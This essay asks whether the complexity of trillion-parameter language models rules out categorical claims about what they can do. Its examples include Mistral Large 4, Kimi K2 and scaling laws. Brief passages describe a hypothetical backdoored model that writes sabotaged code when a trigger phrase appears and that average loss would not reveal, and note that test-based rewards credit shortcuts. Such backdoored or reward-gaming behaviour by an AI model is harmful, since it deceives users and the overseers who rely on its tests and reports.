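# Does the complexity of large neural networks make categorical claims about their capabilities unreliable?

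## What is known about a model with a trillion parameters

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a passage, the network computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Software picks a token, adds it to the passage and runs the network again, repeating until the answer is complete. Engineers call this use of a finished network "inference". The network is a fixed pattern of multiplications and additions. Models of the same design differ in their parameters, or weights, a very long list of numbers set earlier by a process called training.

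The largest models now have more than a trillion parameters, and people disagree about what that implies. Some think nobody can say categorically what such a complex system can or cannot do. Others reply that people understand the network's algorithms in principle because they designed the network and its training. Many engineers would say that full understanding matters less than either side thinks, since people often make reliable claims about systems that nobody fully understands. It is hard to make sense of any of these positions without some idea of what the parameters are and what they do.

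### Inside the network

Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, is a useful example because it is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its parameters. Mistral released them on 29 October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Mistral (2026) reports a total of 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 52 billion are "active", plus a separate 1.6-billion-parameter network for images. *Meet Le Chonk*, ITPro's article on the preview a few weeks earlier, gave the active figure as 49 billion. Some models are larger. *Kimi K3*, the model card from Mistral's Chinese competitor Moonshot AI, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active.

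The gap between total and active parameters comes from a design called mixture of experts. Most of the network is divided into many small sub-networks, called experts, and a selector switches on only a few for each token. Large 4 has 128 experts and uses four of them at each step, plus one that is always on, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), going from 32 experts to 1,024 raised the parameter count (excluding the tables that encode words) from about 38 million to nearly 1.1 billion. Computation per word rose only from 8.4 to 8.5 million operations, while perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, fell from 40.4 to 32.7.

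The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) is the best guide to the inside of such a network. It describes an older Moonshot model that is almost the same size as Large 4. The Moonshot model has 1.04 trillion parameters, 32.6 billion of them active, and 61 layers, with the output of each layer serving as the input of the next. A token enters as a list of 7,168 numbers, and every layer changes the list, first by attention and then by the experts.

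Attention brings in information from elsewhere in the passage. Each layer has 64 attention heads, and each head multiplies every token's list by three tables of parameters, which yields a query, a key and a value for that token. The head then computes

O = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

In the attention formula softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, QKᵀ compares each token's query with the keys of the others and gives a score for every pair. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of a query, keeps the scores in a manageable range. Softmax turns one token's scores into positive weights that add up to one, and multiplying by V averages the values using those weights. Suppose that in "Anna lost her keys, so she called a locksmith" an attention head gives most of the weight at "she" to "Anna". The head then adds information about Anna to the list of numbers representing "she". The head's tables of numbers and its role both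 come from training, and no engineer chose that role.

The experts work on each token's list separately. Each expert in Kimi K2 consists of three tables of 7,168 by 2,048 numbers, or about 44 million parameters. Every layer but one has 384 of these experts, which together hold slightly more than a trillion parameters, nearly all of the model's total. In each of these sixty layers, a token passes through a shared expert and eight of the 384. The network selects the eight separately for each token and layer, from about 10^16 possible combinations.

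Reading a trillion numbers at one per second would take about 31,700 years. Each active parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so Large 4, with 52 billion active parameters, performs about 104 billion operations per token. Someone doing those by hand, one per second, would need some 3,300 years to produce a single token. This is an undercount for long passages, because attention adds computation that grows with the length of the text. The Kimi Team calculated that using 128 attention heads instead of 64 would have raised the computation by 83% at 128,000 tokens.

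The parameter count is not a good measure of a model's complexity. The statistician Alicia Curth and her colleagues found that adding parameters sometimes makes a model more complex and sometimes less, depending on the parameters' values and how training uses them (*Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why*, MIT Technology Review, 2024). In the extreme case, an untrained network whose trillion parameters are still random performs its hundred billion operations per token but produces gibberish.

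### How training sets the numbers

Training starts from that gibberish. The training software feeds the network a stretch of text and compares its probabilities with the token that came next. The penalty, or loss, is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the right token. The loss is 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 4.6 when p is 0.01. The software then uses calculus to find, for every parameter, the direction in which a small change would lower the loss, and makes that change. The Kimi Team trained on 15.5 trillion tokens in batches of 67 million, or about 230,000 rounds of adjustment.

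Engineers can partly predict the result. The Kimi Team used small experiments to fit a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's prediction error, or loss, to its size, data or computing power. Their law covered the ratio of all experts to active ones. It predicted that a ratio of 48 would reach a given loss with 1.69 times less computation than a ratio of 8, so they built the full model with a ratio of 48. But the loss is an average over all kinds of text, and nobody can tell from it whether the model will be able to repair a faulty program, for example.

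After this stage, a network continues text but does little else on request. Developers therefore train it further, first on examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning, in which the network attempts tasks and software adjusts its parameters according to how well it did. For mathematics and programming, the Kimi Team based rewards on results a computer can check, such as whether a program passes its tests. For creative writing, which has no such check, the model compared and ranked its own answers.

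The rule for checkable tasks is fairly simple. The network makes several attempts at a problem, and the software computes each attempt's reward r and the average reward r̄. It then adjusts the parameters so that the probability of each attempt moves towards its old value times

exp((r − r̄) / τ)

where τ is a constant that holds the changes down. If one attempt in four passes and earns a reward of 1, the average is 0.25. The successful attempt scores 0.75 above the average and becomes more likely, while the three failures score 0.25 below and become less likely. Nothing in the rule concerns how the successful attempt came about. A sound method and a lucky shortcut earn the same reward if both pass the tests.

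This later training can change a great deal without changing the size of the model. Mistral kept up reinforcement learning on Large 4 for three weeks after the preview, and its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of coding tasks in a computer's command line, rose from 28% to 41%. (The lower figure is Mistral's own measurement.)

### Task, algorithm, implementation

People know a great deal about such a model, but it isn't obvious whether they know how it works. The cognitive scientist David Marr proposed that one can describe any system that processes information at three levels: the task it performs, the algorithm (the procedure it follows and the way it represents what it works on), and the implementation (the physical or numerical machinery that carries out the procedure).

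A hand-coded chess program has the task of picking a move that helps to win the game, and its implementation is C++ code and a processor that executes it. Many procedures are possible between the task and the implementation. The program might look up positions in a stored table of openings. It might try every sequence of moves to a depth of three, count a knight as three points and a rook as five, and choose the line with the best total. Two programs with the same task and the same processor can use completely different procedures.

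An opponent would most like to know the procedure a chess program uses to choose its moves. A program that looks three moves ahead will fall into a trap that closes on the fourth. One that only looks up stored positions will go wrong as soon as the game reaches a position it hasn't stored. Anyone who knows the first program's procedure can say categorically, without having played against it, that it cannot detect the trap. Knowing that the program plays chess, or knowing the voltage on every wire in its processor, does not by itself justify that claim.

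The implementation of a trained network is known exactly. All of Large 4's parameters can be downloaded, and the arithmetic that uses them is public. Engineers can also intervene precisely at this level. In a trial run with a smaller model, the Kimi Team saw the scores inside some attention heads exceed 1,000, which can derail training. They added a rule that shrinks a head's query and key tables whenever its largest score exceeds 100, and Kimi K2 then trained without any spikes in its loss. The rule uses only each head's largest score, so it works equally well whatever the head is computing, and the engineers did not need to know what that was.

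The training goal is also exact. Training first lowers the average of −log p, then raises the reward. This determines how the network is scored, but it doesn't specify what the network will be able to do. For example, records of chess games are text, and predicting the next move in them well requires some grasp of chess, but the formula contains nothing about chess, French or fixing faulty programs.

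The procedure a model follows is only partly known. Kimi K2 can't rely solely on stored training text, because it was trained on about fifteen tokens per parameter, too many to keep word for word. But many other procedures are possible, and training can move a network from one to another without anyone intending it. MIT Technology Review reports that two OpenAI researchers, Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards, tried to teach a language model to add. The model memorised the sums in its training set and failed on new ones. They then accidentally left some runs going for days instead of hours, and the resulting models could add pairs of numbers that weren't in the training set. Burda and Edwards knew the task and the network's arithmetic throughout, but they learned from tests that the procedure had changed.

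Researchers have since recovered parts of the procedure in a number of networks, but nobody has a full account of it for a network the size of Large 4. People disagree about whether knowing the task and the implementation already counts as understanding the system, partly because they disagree about what "understanding" means. The chess program suggests that knowing the procedure would help most in predicting what a model can do.

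### Four kinds of claim

A capability is a task that a model can do under stated conditions, which include the prompt, the tools, the time and the number of tries. The claim that Large 4 solves fewer than a third of the Terminal-Bench tasks was true of the preview in early October, but false of the model that had the same name by the end of the month. Refusals also make scores hard to interpret. ITPro reports Mistral's claim that Large 4 solved 93% of the exercises in Cybench, a test of hacking skill, while the rival models Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused parts of the task. Mistral has an obvious interest in the comparison, but if its explanation is right, the low scores reflect how developers trained those models to respond and are very little evidence of what the models could do if they didn't refuse.

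A categorical claim states that a model, or a kind of model, can or cannot do something, with no probability or conditions attached. Agnosticism means withholding judgement on whether the model has the capability. Someone can be agnostic about whether Large 4 would find a particular security flaw and still be quite sure that it can write a sentence in French. Agnosticism also differs from a low estimate, because someone who puts the chance at 5% has made a judgement that later evidence can count against.

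Categorical claims differ a good deal in the evidence they need. One well-documented run is enough to support the claim "This model did X", provided that someone has checked that no person helped and that the answer was not already in the training data. The size of the network hardly matters, because the claim is about the model's output.

The claim "this model cannot do X" covers every possible run, including runs with prompts that nobody has thought of yet. Each failure is evidence for the claim, but only from one run, and a model that succeeds once in a hundred tries will usually fail twenty times in a row. Because the procedure Large 4 follows is unknown, claims about what it cannot do must rest mostly on failed attempts, whereas the limits of the three-move chess program could be deduced from its algorithm.

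"No model of this kind can ever do X" is a claim about a design. It has to hold for every possible setting of the parameters, so the particular trillion values in Large 4 are irrelevant, and the natural support is a mathematical proof about the architecture. Whether such a proof applies depends on what counts as the same kind of model. A proof about one pass through 61 layers may not hold once the same network can write out intermediate steps and read them back, or call a calculator. The word "ever" also extends the claim to larger successors, and Kimi K3 already has 2.7 times as many parameters as Kimi K2.

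People often confuse these three with a different kind of remark, "it does X but does not understand". Someone who says this accepts that the model can do X. Two people can agree on the result of every past and future test and still disagree about whether the model understands anything, just as a player who loses to a chess program can deny that it understands chess. The confusion starts when someone goes from "it does not understand addition" to "so it will fail on longer sums". That conclusion may well be true, but it is a prediction about longer sums, and people can test it without first agreeing on what understanding is.

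## The case for agnosticism about systems too complex to reason through

Agnostics about large models start from the gap between what engineers design and what training produces. Their argument is short:

1. Whether a model can do a task depends on the procedure it learned in training.
2. Nobody can follow that procedure through a trillion parameters.
3. So nobody can say flatly what the model can or cannot do.

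Nobody knows Large 4's procedure the way an opponent can know the three-move chess program's. Someone who spent 3,300 years doing the arithmetic for one token by hand would end up with only a long list of products and sums.

In CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton* (2023), the interviewer, Scott Pelley, objected that people had designed these systems. Hinton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, disagreed. He said people had designed the learning algorithm, which is "a bit like designing the principle of evolution". The algorithm then works on data and produces a complicated network, he said, and nobody really understands how that network does what it does. The comparison is a good one, because someone could understand natural selection completely without knowing whether an octopus can open a jar.

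In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, compares training a model to growing a plant. A gardener chooses the species, the water and the trellis, and these roughly determine where the plant grows but not its exact shape. He thinks developers therefore can't set firm limits on what a model will do. They can add filters to block dangerous answers, but users can trick a model in a huge number of ways, and the only way to find out whether a trick works is to try it.

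The popular version of the argument relies more on size. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, so many variables go into each choice of word that even experts can't explain exactly why a model chooses the one it does. Axios adds that the creators don't know how smart or independent their models could become, which is a different problem. Hinton told Pelley that nobody knows what is going on in a large network "any more than we know what's going on in your brain". But anyone watching the interview could say flatly that Pelley speaks English, without being able to explain why he chose any of his words.

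In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025), the computer-security researcher Nicholas Carlini argues for wide margins of error. He wrote that he wouldn't be surprised if, within three to five years, language models outdid human experts at most paid intellectual work, or if they had just become cheaper and somewhat better. Physics explains why nobody can reach the moon by building taller towers or by switching from towers to hot-air balloons, but Carlini knows of no such law for language models. People have instead proposed limits that models would never pass, and models have passed several of them, including one of his own. He had been fairly sure that a network trained to predict the next token couldn't stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs.

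This is mainly an argument about claims of the form "no model of this kind can ever do X". A complete account of how Large 4 works would do little to answer it, since it might not apply to the model's successors. Carlini also gives an example of how a correct limit can mislead. Physics ruled out building a computer with a million vacuum tubes per square inch, and nobody has built one. But anyone who concluded that computers would stay big was wrong, because engineers switched to transistors.

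Hinton is not agnostic about what models can do. He gave GPT-4 a riddle about a house whose rooms are white, blue or yellow. Yellow paint fades to white within a year, and he wanted every room to be white in two years. GPT-4 advised repainting the blue rooms and leaving the yellow ones, and added that painting the yellow rooms would waste resources. When Pelley asked whether GPT-4 understands, Hinton said that it "definitely" does, because predicting the next word very accurately requires understanding the sentences. If so, any procedure that predicts text that well must understand it, and Hinton doesn't need to know which one GPT-4 uses. People can dispute this argument and what he means by "understanding", but his position is consistent, because he thinks he can draw a conclusion about the network without following what happens inside it.

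### Which steps matter

In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, the philosopher Paul Humphreys (2009) called a process "epistemically opaque" to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements at that time. These elements are roughly the steps that bear on whether the result is justified. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to ever know all of them. Humphreys thought that most computer simulations are essentially opaque to humans because they involve far too many steps for any person or group to check.

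Large 4 looks opaque to everyone by this standard, but a lot depends on what counts as "relevant". Humphreys points out that one reader of a proof may need a step that another finds too trivial to mention, and he adds in a footnote that relevance depends on the kind of process. With capabilities, it also depends on the claim. Explaining why Large 4 produced one word rather than another might require knowing a great many of its hundred billion operations. But we can know without examining any of them that it can't print a million digits of π in a reply of a thousand tokens, whatever its parameters are, because no token is anywhere near a thousand digits long.

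Opacity can also be temporary. Researchers often run a simulation step by step because they can't solve its equations. Humphreys notes that if mathematicians later found a general solution, people could reason directly from the equations to the result without following every step, and the opacity would disappear. Amodei hopes for something comparable with language models, and wrote that he would bet strongly on researchers being able, within five to ten years, to diagnose problems reliably by looking inside even very advanced models. Size may not be the main obstacle either, since some tiny networks are also hard to analyse. The claim that nobody can follow the procedure is therefore safest when limited to present methods.

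Humphreys didn't think that opacity made simulations untrustworthy. He called computers superior "epistemic authorities" in a growing number of sciences, and raised the hard question of how people could evaluate methods that go beyond their own abilities. Raising that question is different from claiming that nobody can know anything about the output.

Agnostics can also appeal to the physicist Philip Anderson's *More Is Different* (1972), which accepts that everything in nature obeys a few simple laws but denies that scientists can work out from them how large collections of particles behave. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that knowing a network's arithmetic is enough to know its abilities. But Anderson also argued that large collections have laws of their own, which scientists can discover by studying them directly. Chemists, for example, knew a great deal about which substances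 react with which long before anyone had quantum mechanics. This is a problem for anyone who concludes that the behaviour of the whole is unknowable because it is hard to work out from the parts.

### Can anyone write a model down as rules?

Quan Cheng of Tsinghua University tries to prove something stronger in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026). The paper compares language models with expert systems, the programs that engineers built in the 1980s by interviewing specialists and encoding their knowledge as if–then rules. Cheng argues that if someone could fully explain a language model, a set of human-readable rules would describe what it does on every input, and that set would be equivalent to an expert system. But decades of experience have shown that expert systems are strictly weaker than language models, which contradicts this equivalence.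 Cheng concludes that no set of readable rules covers everything a language model does, and that the valuable capabilities must lie in the part the rules leave out.

Cheng's argument changes the meaning of "expert system" partway through. At first the term covers any set of readable rules that anyone could ever write, but when Cheng turns to history, it covers only the rules that people did write. The weakness of those rules is evidence about the method of interviewing experts, but it doesn't show that no better set of rules exists. In 1985 someone could have argued in the same way that no hand-written program would ever beat the world chess champion, since all the existing ones were too weak. IBM's Deep Blue, whose chess knowledge was largely hand-written, did so in 1997.

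In one sense, Large 4's parameters are already a complete set of rules for it. Each parameter amounts to a readable instruction, such as "multiply this number by 0.031 and add the result to that one". Together with the public arithmetic, these trillion instructions reproduce everything the model does, so they are exactly as capable as the model. Cheng would presumably reply that no human can read a trillion instructions, which is true. But if "human-readable" means short enough for a person to read, Cheng still has to show that no set of rules that short could match a language model, and the history of the 1980s can't show that.

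Cheng comes close to conceding the point when discussing Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi*. Cook Ding's best cut depends on the angle of his wrist, the thickness of the blade, the gaps between the bones and many other factors, all of which interact. Cheng says that a thick enough manual could describe this skill in theory, but that writing one is impossible in practice because the rules are too long to be useful. That is plausible for language models too, but proving it would require measuring how long the rules are.

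The argument's final step also doesn't follow. Even if every readable set of rules leaves something out, the omitted part need not be the valuable part. For example, a set of rules that failed only on garbled text would still be incomplete. Cheng cites a more modest theorem from algorithmic information theory, that any explanation significantly simpler than the model must fail on some inputs. This would rule out an explanation that is both short and perfect, but it doesn't establish how many inputs a short explanation would get wrong, or whether anyone would care about them.

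Cheng's argument wouldn't help the agnostic much even if it worked, because it relies on the claim that language models can do more than expert systems, which is itself a categorical claim about capabilities. That claim is surely correct, but people learned this by using both kinds of program, not by tracing a procedure through the parameters.

### A litre of air

A litre of air at room temperature contains about 2.5 × 10^22 molecules, or 25 billion for each parameter of a trillion-parameter model. The molecules move at hundreds of metres per second and each of them collides with others billions of times a second. Nobody can follow this process. But anyone who knows the temperature can work out the pressure from

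PV = NkT

where P is the pressure, V the volume, N the number of molecules, T the absolute temperature and k a constant.

The huge number of molecules makes some claims safer. If each molecule in a bottle is equally likely to be in the left or the right half, independently of the others, the chance that all N are in the left half at a given moment is 1/2^N. With ten molecules that is one in 1,024, and it would be rash to say it won't happen. With the 2.5 × 10^22 molecules in a litre of air, the probability has more than 10^21 zeros after the decimal point before the first nonzero digit. The number of molecules in the left half typically differs from the expected number by a fraction of about 1/√N, which is 10% for a hundred molecules and roughly six parts in a trillion for the litre of air.

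So the agnostic's conclusion doesn't follow from the two premises. Air pressure depends on what the molecules do, and nobody can trace what they all do, but people still know the pressure. The argument would be valid with a further premise, that nobody can know the result of a process without tracing it, but air pressure is a counterexample to that premise.

Even following a system's computation step by step might not show what the system can do. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer that could track every molecule in a glass of water. It would produce a mountain of computer tape, and Weinberg asked how anyone would recognise the water's turbulence or temperature in it. Someone with a complete record of Large 4's multiplications would have the same problem working out whether it can repair a faulty program.

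The forum post *Deep neural networks are not opaque* takes the comparison further. It likens the usual description of a network, in terms of weights and activations, to describing a gas atom by atom. That is too detailed for most purposes, and the post recommends looking for quantities that play the role of temperature, pressure and volume. Average loss, which scaling laws partly predict, is a reasonable candidate.

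But the comparison with a gas is weaker than this suggests, because the 1/√N rule works when the molecules are nearly independent and the question is about their average. Training adjusts a network's parameters jointly, so they aren't independent, and most questions about capabilities aren't about averages. Suppose a model writes sabotaged code whenever a certain phrase appears in the prompt, and the affected passages make up one token in a billion. Even if the loss on those tokens is higher by 10, which is a very large error, the average loss rises by only 0.00000001. Engineers could predict the average loss almost perfectly without knowing that the model does this.

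### What is left of the argument

The gas shows that some claims are safe even though nobody can follow the underlying process, and the sabotaged code shows that others are not. What separates them is whether the claim depends on the part that nobody knows. Let E be the evidence about a model, including its design, its training and its test results, and let h be a procedure that the model might be using. The probability of a claim C is then

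P(C | E) = Σ P(C | h, E) × P(h | E)

where the sum runs over all the possible procedures. If C is about equally probable under every procedure that fits the evidence, it makes no difference which one the model uses. If C is nearly certain under some of them and nearly impossible under others, then someone who doesn't know the procedure doesn't know whether C is true.

Some OpenAI models first memorised the sums in their training set and later learned to add. A model gets those sums right with either method, so people can say categorically that it can do them. But the two methods give different results on new sums, so someone who has seen only the training results should be agnostic about whether the model can do new sums.

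This agnosticism need not last. Suppose that a model which has memorised its sums gets a new one right by luck one time in a hundred, and that a model which has learned to add gets it right 99 times in a hundred. Someone who starts by thinking the two equally likely should, after one correct answer to a new sum, think it 99 times likelier that the model has learned to add. After two it is about 9,800 times. Nobody has looked at a single parameter. (Real models may be using many procedures besides these two, so the evidence is rarely this clean.)

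The weaker conclusion is that people should be agnostic about claims that depend on the unknown procedure while the evidence fits more than one possible procedure. I think this is correct, and it applies to many claims, including most claims that a model will never do some particular harmful thing.

Agnosticism applies to claims that a model can do something as much as to claims that it can't. Someone who says that Large 4 can't find a new kind of security flaw because it only predicts words is guessing at the procedure the model uses, and so is someone who says that it surely can because it has read all the textbooks. Amodei makes a similar point about danger. He argues that because people can't see inside models, they struggle both to rule out that a model would deceive them or seek power and to get definitive evidence that it would. He says he can sympathise both with those who find the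 theoretical arguments for such dangers compelling and with those who find them laughable.

People often apply the argument in one direction only. When a sceptic says that models can't do X, an enthusiast answers that the system is too complex for anyone to say that. This may be a good answer, but it isn't evidence that models can do X, and the enthusiast often goes on as if it were. Carlini writes that if he claimed it was possible to build a magic box that does everything a human can do but better, he would have to show it, and it wouldn't be enough to say that nobody can prove it impossible.

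Another mistake is to treat not knowing as a 50% chance. Suppose someone who knows nothing about a model's arithmetic puts the chance that it can reliably multiply three-digit numbers at 50%, and does the same for twenty-digit numbers. A model that can multiply twenty-digit numbers can presumably multiply three-digit ones. So the two estimates, which were meant to assume nothing, leave no probability for a model that can do three digits but not twenty, which is surely one of the likelier cases.

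Carlini's own estimates are a better example of how to be uncertain. He takes both of his extreme futures seriously but thinks neither is likely, and he expects something in between. He still believes that some fundamental obstacle will stop models from improving exponentially, though he admits he has no idea what it will be. He also invites sceptics to list problems that they are confident no model will solve soon, but that humans find trivial. He puts the chance that the models would win after a year or two at about 70%, so he is not strictly agnostic on that question.

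## The case that the algorithms are understood in principle

Some researchers think that people understand large networks about as well as they understand other complicated machines, and that talk of unknowable complexity mostly helps companies with something to sell. Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) make this case most forcefully in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, a preprint from Radboud University. They object to extending "mysterianism", the idea that humans can't understand the human mind, to machines that humans built, and call doing so "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst".

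### What the builders know

The argument begins with the fact that a network's builders know its structure, its purpose and the mathematical function it is trained to approximate. Large 4's structure is the arrangement of layers, attention heads and experts that Mistral's engineers chose. Its purpose is to answer requests, and the function it approximates takes a passage and returns a probability for every possible next token. A biologist studying an octopus, by contrast, starts with no wiring diagram and has no designer to ask. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta makes the milder point that it would be wrong to call networks literally black boxes when their builders know so much about the inside.

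The parts are simple too. A unit in a basic network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and squeezes the total into a number between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b))

Statisticians call this formula logistic regression and have used it for decades, for example to estimate someone's chance of having heart disease from their age and blood pressure. It is well understood. Guest and colleagues ask what changes when there are hundreds or thousands of such units, if people understand one. The programmer Alon Zakai, who writes online as kripken, later quoted this passage in a reply.

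Guest and colleagues say the amount of data is what changed. *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks* lists nine thousand data points in 1988, 14 million in the picture collection ImageNet in 2018, and, by 2025, nearly everything people have put on the internet. Guest and colleagues compare a network to a database, which stores data without understanding it. They accept that people don't understand the data inside a model, but they don't think this makes the model itself mysterious.

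They also don't think it matters that nobody can predict what a network will write. They say that all computational systems, "from pendulums to databases", behave in ways people can't predict or control. One of their examples is the double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from the end of another. Its equations are short, but a tiny difference in the starting position soon leads to a completely different motion. Physicists don't take this to mean that they don't understand double pendulums.

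This argument is stronger than it may look, because understanding a double pendulum supports some categorical claims about it. After someone releases it from rest, the centre of mass of its weights can't rise above its starting height unless something adds energy. A physicist can be sure of this without being able to predict where either weight will be in a minute. If networks are similar, their design might support categorical claims about what they can't do, even though nobody can predict their individual answers.

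Guest and colleagues also have an explanation for why so many experts say otherwise. They think "understanding" is not a technical term in these discussions, and that people have co-opted the word to sell AI by making it seem mysterious. The complaint is not new. The psychologist Tal Yarkoni called the same attitude "mysterian" in a 2016 talk, *What does it mean to 'understand' what a neural network is doing?*

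Some companies surely benefit from the idea that neural networks are mysterious, but others benefit from denying it. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes how the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president in 2023, and later the UK Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. The firm was arguing that openly released models were safe. Researchers who study the insides of models at the leading companies publicly rejected the claim that the problem was resolved. Both sides have commercial allies, so who profits can't settle whether people understand networks.

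### Does the mechanism explain the behaviour?

A related argument appeared in *Nature* in the spring of 2026, in an exchange about intelligence. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued that it does. Erika Johnson's account for their university describes three tiers of evidence, from lowest to highest: ordinary conversation; expert work, such as olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problems in several fields; and revolutionary discovery, which few humans ever achieve. Chen and colleagues think the best models have reached the first two. They reason by inference to the best explanation. People credit each other with intelligence because it best explains what they do and say, so they should apply the same standard to models.

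Two months later, Vannacci (2026) replied in a letter, *AI and the human mind*, that the two cases are different. Nobody fully knows what mechanism produces human thought, he argues, so intelligence is the best explanation available for what humans do. But people do know that "statistical optimization of token prediction" produces a language model's output, and he thinks this is a sufficient explanation without adding intelligence. In a longer piece in Italian, *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, he accepts that it is often hard to retrace how a model arrived at a particular output. He calls such a system complex but not mysterious, because people know its architecture and training goal.

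People often reason this way, and they are often right to. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) gives the example of a student who copies the answers to a test from a key found online. A perfect score is usually good evidence that a student knows the subject, but once the teacher finds out about the key, the score is almost worthless as evidence because the copying explains it.

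But the answer key also gives us reason to expect that the student will do badly on new questions, whereas a model's training on token prediction gives us no such reason. OpenAI trained both GPT-2 and GPT-4 to predict tokens. In a 2024 talk called *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said that GPT-2 struggled with grade-school mathematics while GPT-4 could probably pass most undergraduate mathematics classes. Token prediction can't explain this difference because both models do it. Grzankowski (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, points out that users wouldn't be satisfied with just any next token. A model that answers a question about baking with nonsense is also predicting tokens.

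Predicting tokens also doesn't rule out having an ability. A model might predict the digits after "4,817 + 2,956 =" because it has learned to add, in which case addition is how it makes the prediction. Vannacci's account of the mechanism is incomplete in any case, because it leaves out reinforcement learning.

Vannacci says that establishing general intelligence would require evidence that the known mechanism can't fully account for a system's behaviour. This requirement is strange, because the arithmetic in a computer program accounts for everything the program does. A program could therefore outdo every human at every task and still fail Vannacci's test.

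But his letter is about what to call models, and he doesn't say that any model will fail at a particular task. Chen and colleagues don't claim to know how models work. Johnson quotes one of them, Leon Bergen, as saying that people have built highly capable systems but "do not understand why we were successful".

### What Zakai thinks is missing

In his June 2026 reply to Guest and colleagues, Zakai accepts that people know a network's goals and its arithmetic, which are the top and bottom of Marr's three levels. He thinks the disagreement is about the middle level, the procedure.

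One of his examples is an app that counts carbohydrates for people with diabetes. People designed and built it, everyone knows what it is for, and the code is on the user's phone. But a user would still want to know whether the app takes its values from a database that experts maintain, and whether it allows for nutrients that affect each other's absorption. With an ordinary app, the developers decided these things, so the user can ask them.

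Nobody designed the procedure Large 4 follows, so "we designed and built them" isn't true of it. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why language models are so hard to understand* (2025), researchers have no idea how to choose good parameter values in advance. In *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, the blogger segyges describes training as a search for a way to be a good autocomplete. He says the solution it finds can write a poem that scans, but he has almost no idea what it is.

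So does understanding one unit carry over to many? A small example shows why it might not. Suppose a logistic unit has two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and should answer yes when exactly one of them is 1. It answers yes when p is above one half, which happens when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive. Getting all four cases right requires

- b ≤ 0, so that it answers no to 0 and 0
- w₁ + b > 0, so that it answers yes to 1 and 0
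- w₂ + b > 0, so that it answers yes to 0 and 1
- w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0, so that it answers no to 1 and 1

Adding the two conditions for yes gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Since b is not positive, w₁ + w₂ + b must also be positive, which contradicts the condition for 1 and 1, so no choice of weights works.

Three units can detect when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The first turns on when at least one input is 1, the second when both are, and the third when the first is on and the second is off. Someone who understood a single unit could correctly say, categorically, that it can't do this task. They would be wrong to say the same of a network of such units, even though they understood every part.

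A network with enough units, run in a loop, can in principle carry out any algorithm. Zakai cautions that a particular network may be too small for a given algorithm, and that nobody knows whether training could find every algorithm that would fit. So the theorem doesn't show that Large 4 does anything clever, but it does make it hard to argue that a network is limited because its parts are simple.

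### Does it only store data?

Zakai finds the comparison with a database fascinating but hard to follow, because it leaves out how the network stores its data. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined the most extreme version, a machine now known as Blockhead that retrieves a ready-made answer to every question. In *I Had A Dream*, Aaronson describes an argument with a fellow computer scientist who says that loading the whole internet into a lookup table just makes a bigger pile of garbage. Aaronson begins to object that the number of possible questions grows exponentially.

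As a rough estimate, suppose a question has twenty tokens, with only ten sensible choices for each. There are then 10^20 possible questions, or a hundred million for every parameter of a trillion-parameter model. The model can't store a separate answer for each, so it must handle many questions in the same way.

A network may still have memorised the answer to any particular question. Millière and Buckner note that deep networks can learn randomly assigned labels for millions of examples, where there is no rule to discover. They suggest taking Blockhead as the default explanation and looking for evidence against it. This is a sensible way to treat a good score, especially when the test might be in the training data.

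A model that has too much data to store has to compress the data, and it can do so in very different ways. Zakai borrows an example from the writer Ted Chiang, who in 2023 called ChatGPT a blurry JPEG of the web. Chiang imagined a text file of a million sums. The best way to shrink the file is probably to work out the principles of arithmetic and write a calculator program, which would also get every sum that isn't in the file right. So even if a network only compresses data, it might have learned to add.

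It might also have learned something much cruder. Zakai imagines a chess network that scores a position only by the total value of each side's pieces. This compresses the games a great deal, because it treats all positions with the same pieces as equal. But it would rate a player with much more valuable pieces as well ahead even if that player was about to be checkmated. The two forms of compression lead to very different abilities, and calling both "stored data" doesn't show which one a model uses.

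There is evidence that networks sometimes move from storing examples to working more like Chiang's calculator. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reviews research on "grokking", the sudden change from memorising examples to getting new ones right, which the two OpenAI researchers saw in their addition runs. The network's internal complexity usually falls when this happens, as if it had replaced a long list of answers with a shorter rule. Most of this evidence comes from small networks trained on simple tasks, so it shows that training can produce this change, but not that it did in Large 4.

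The amount of data doesn't determine the result either. Zakai says that larger networks often play better chess than smaller ones after training on the same games. Guest and colleagues are probably right that modern models would be impossible without so much data, but two networks can learn different things from the same data.

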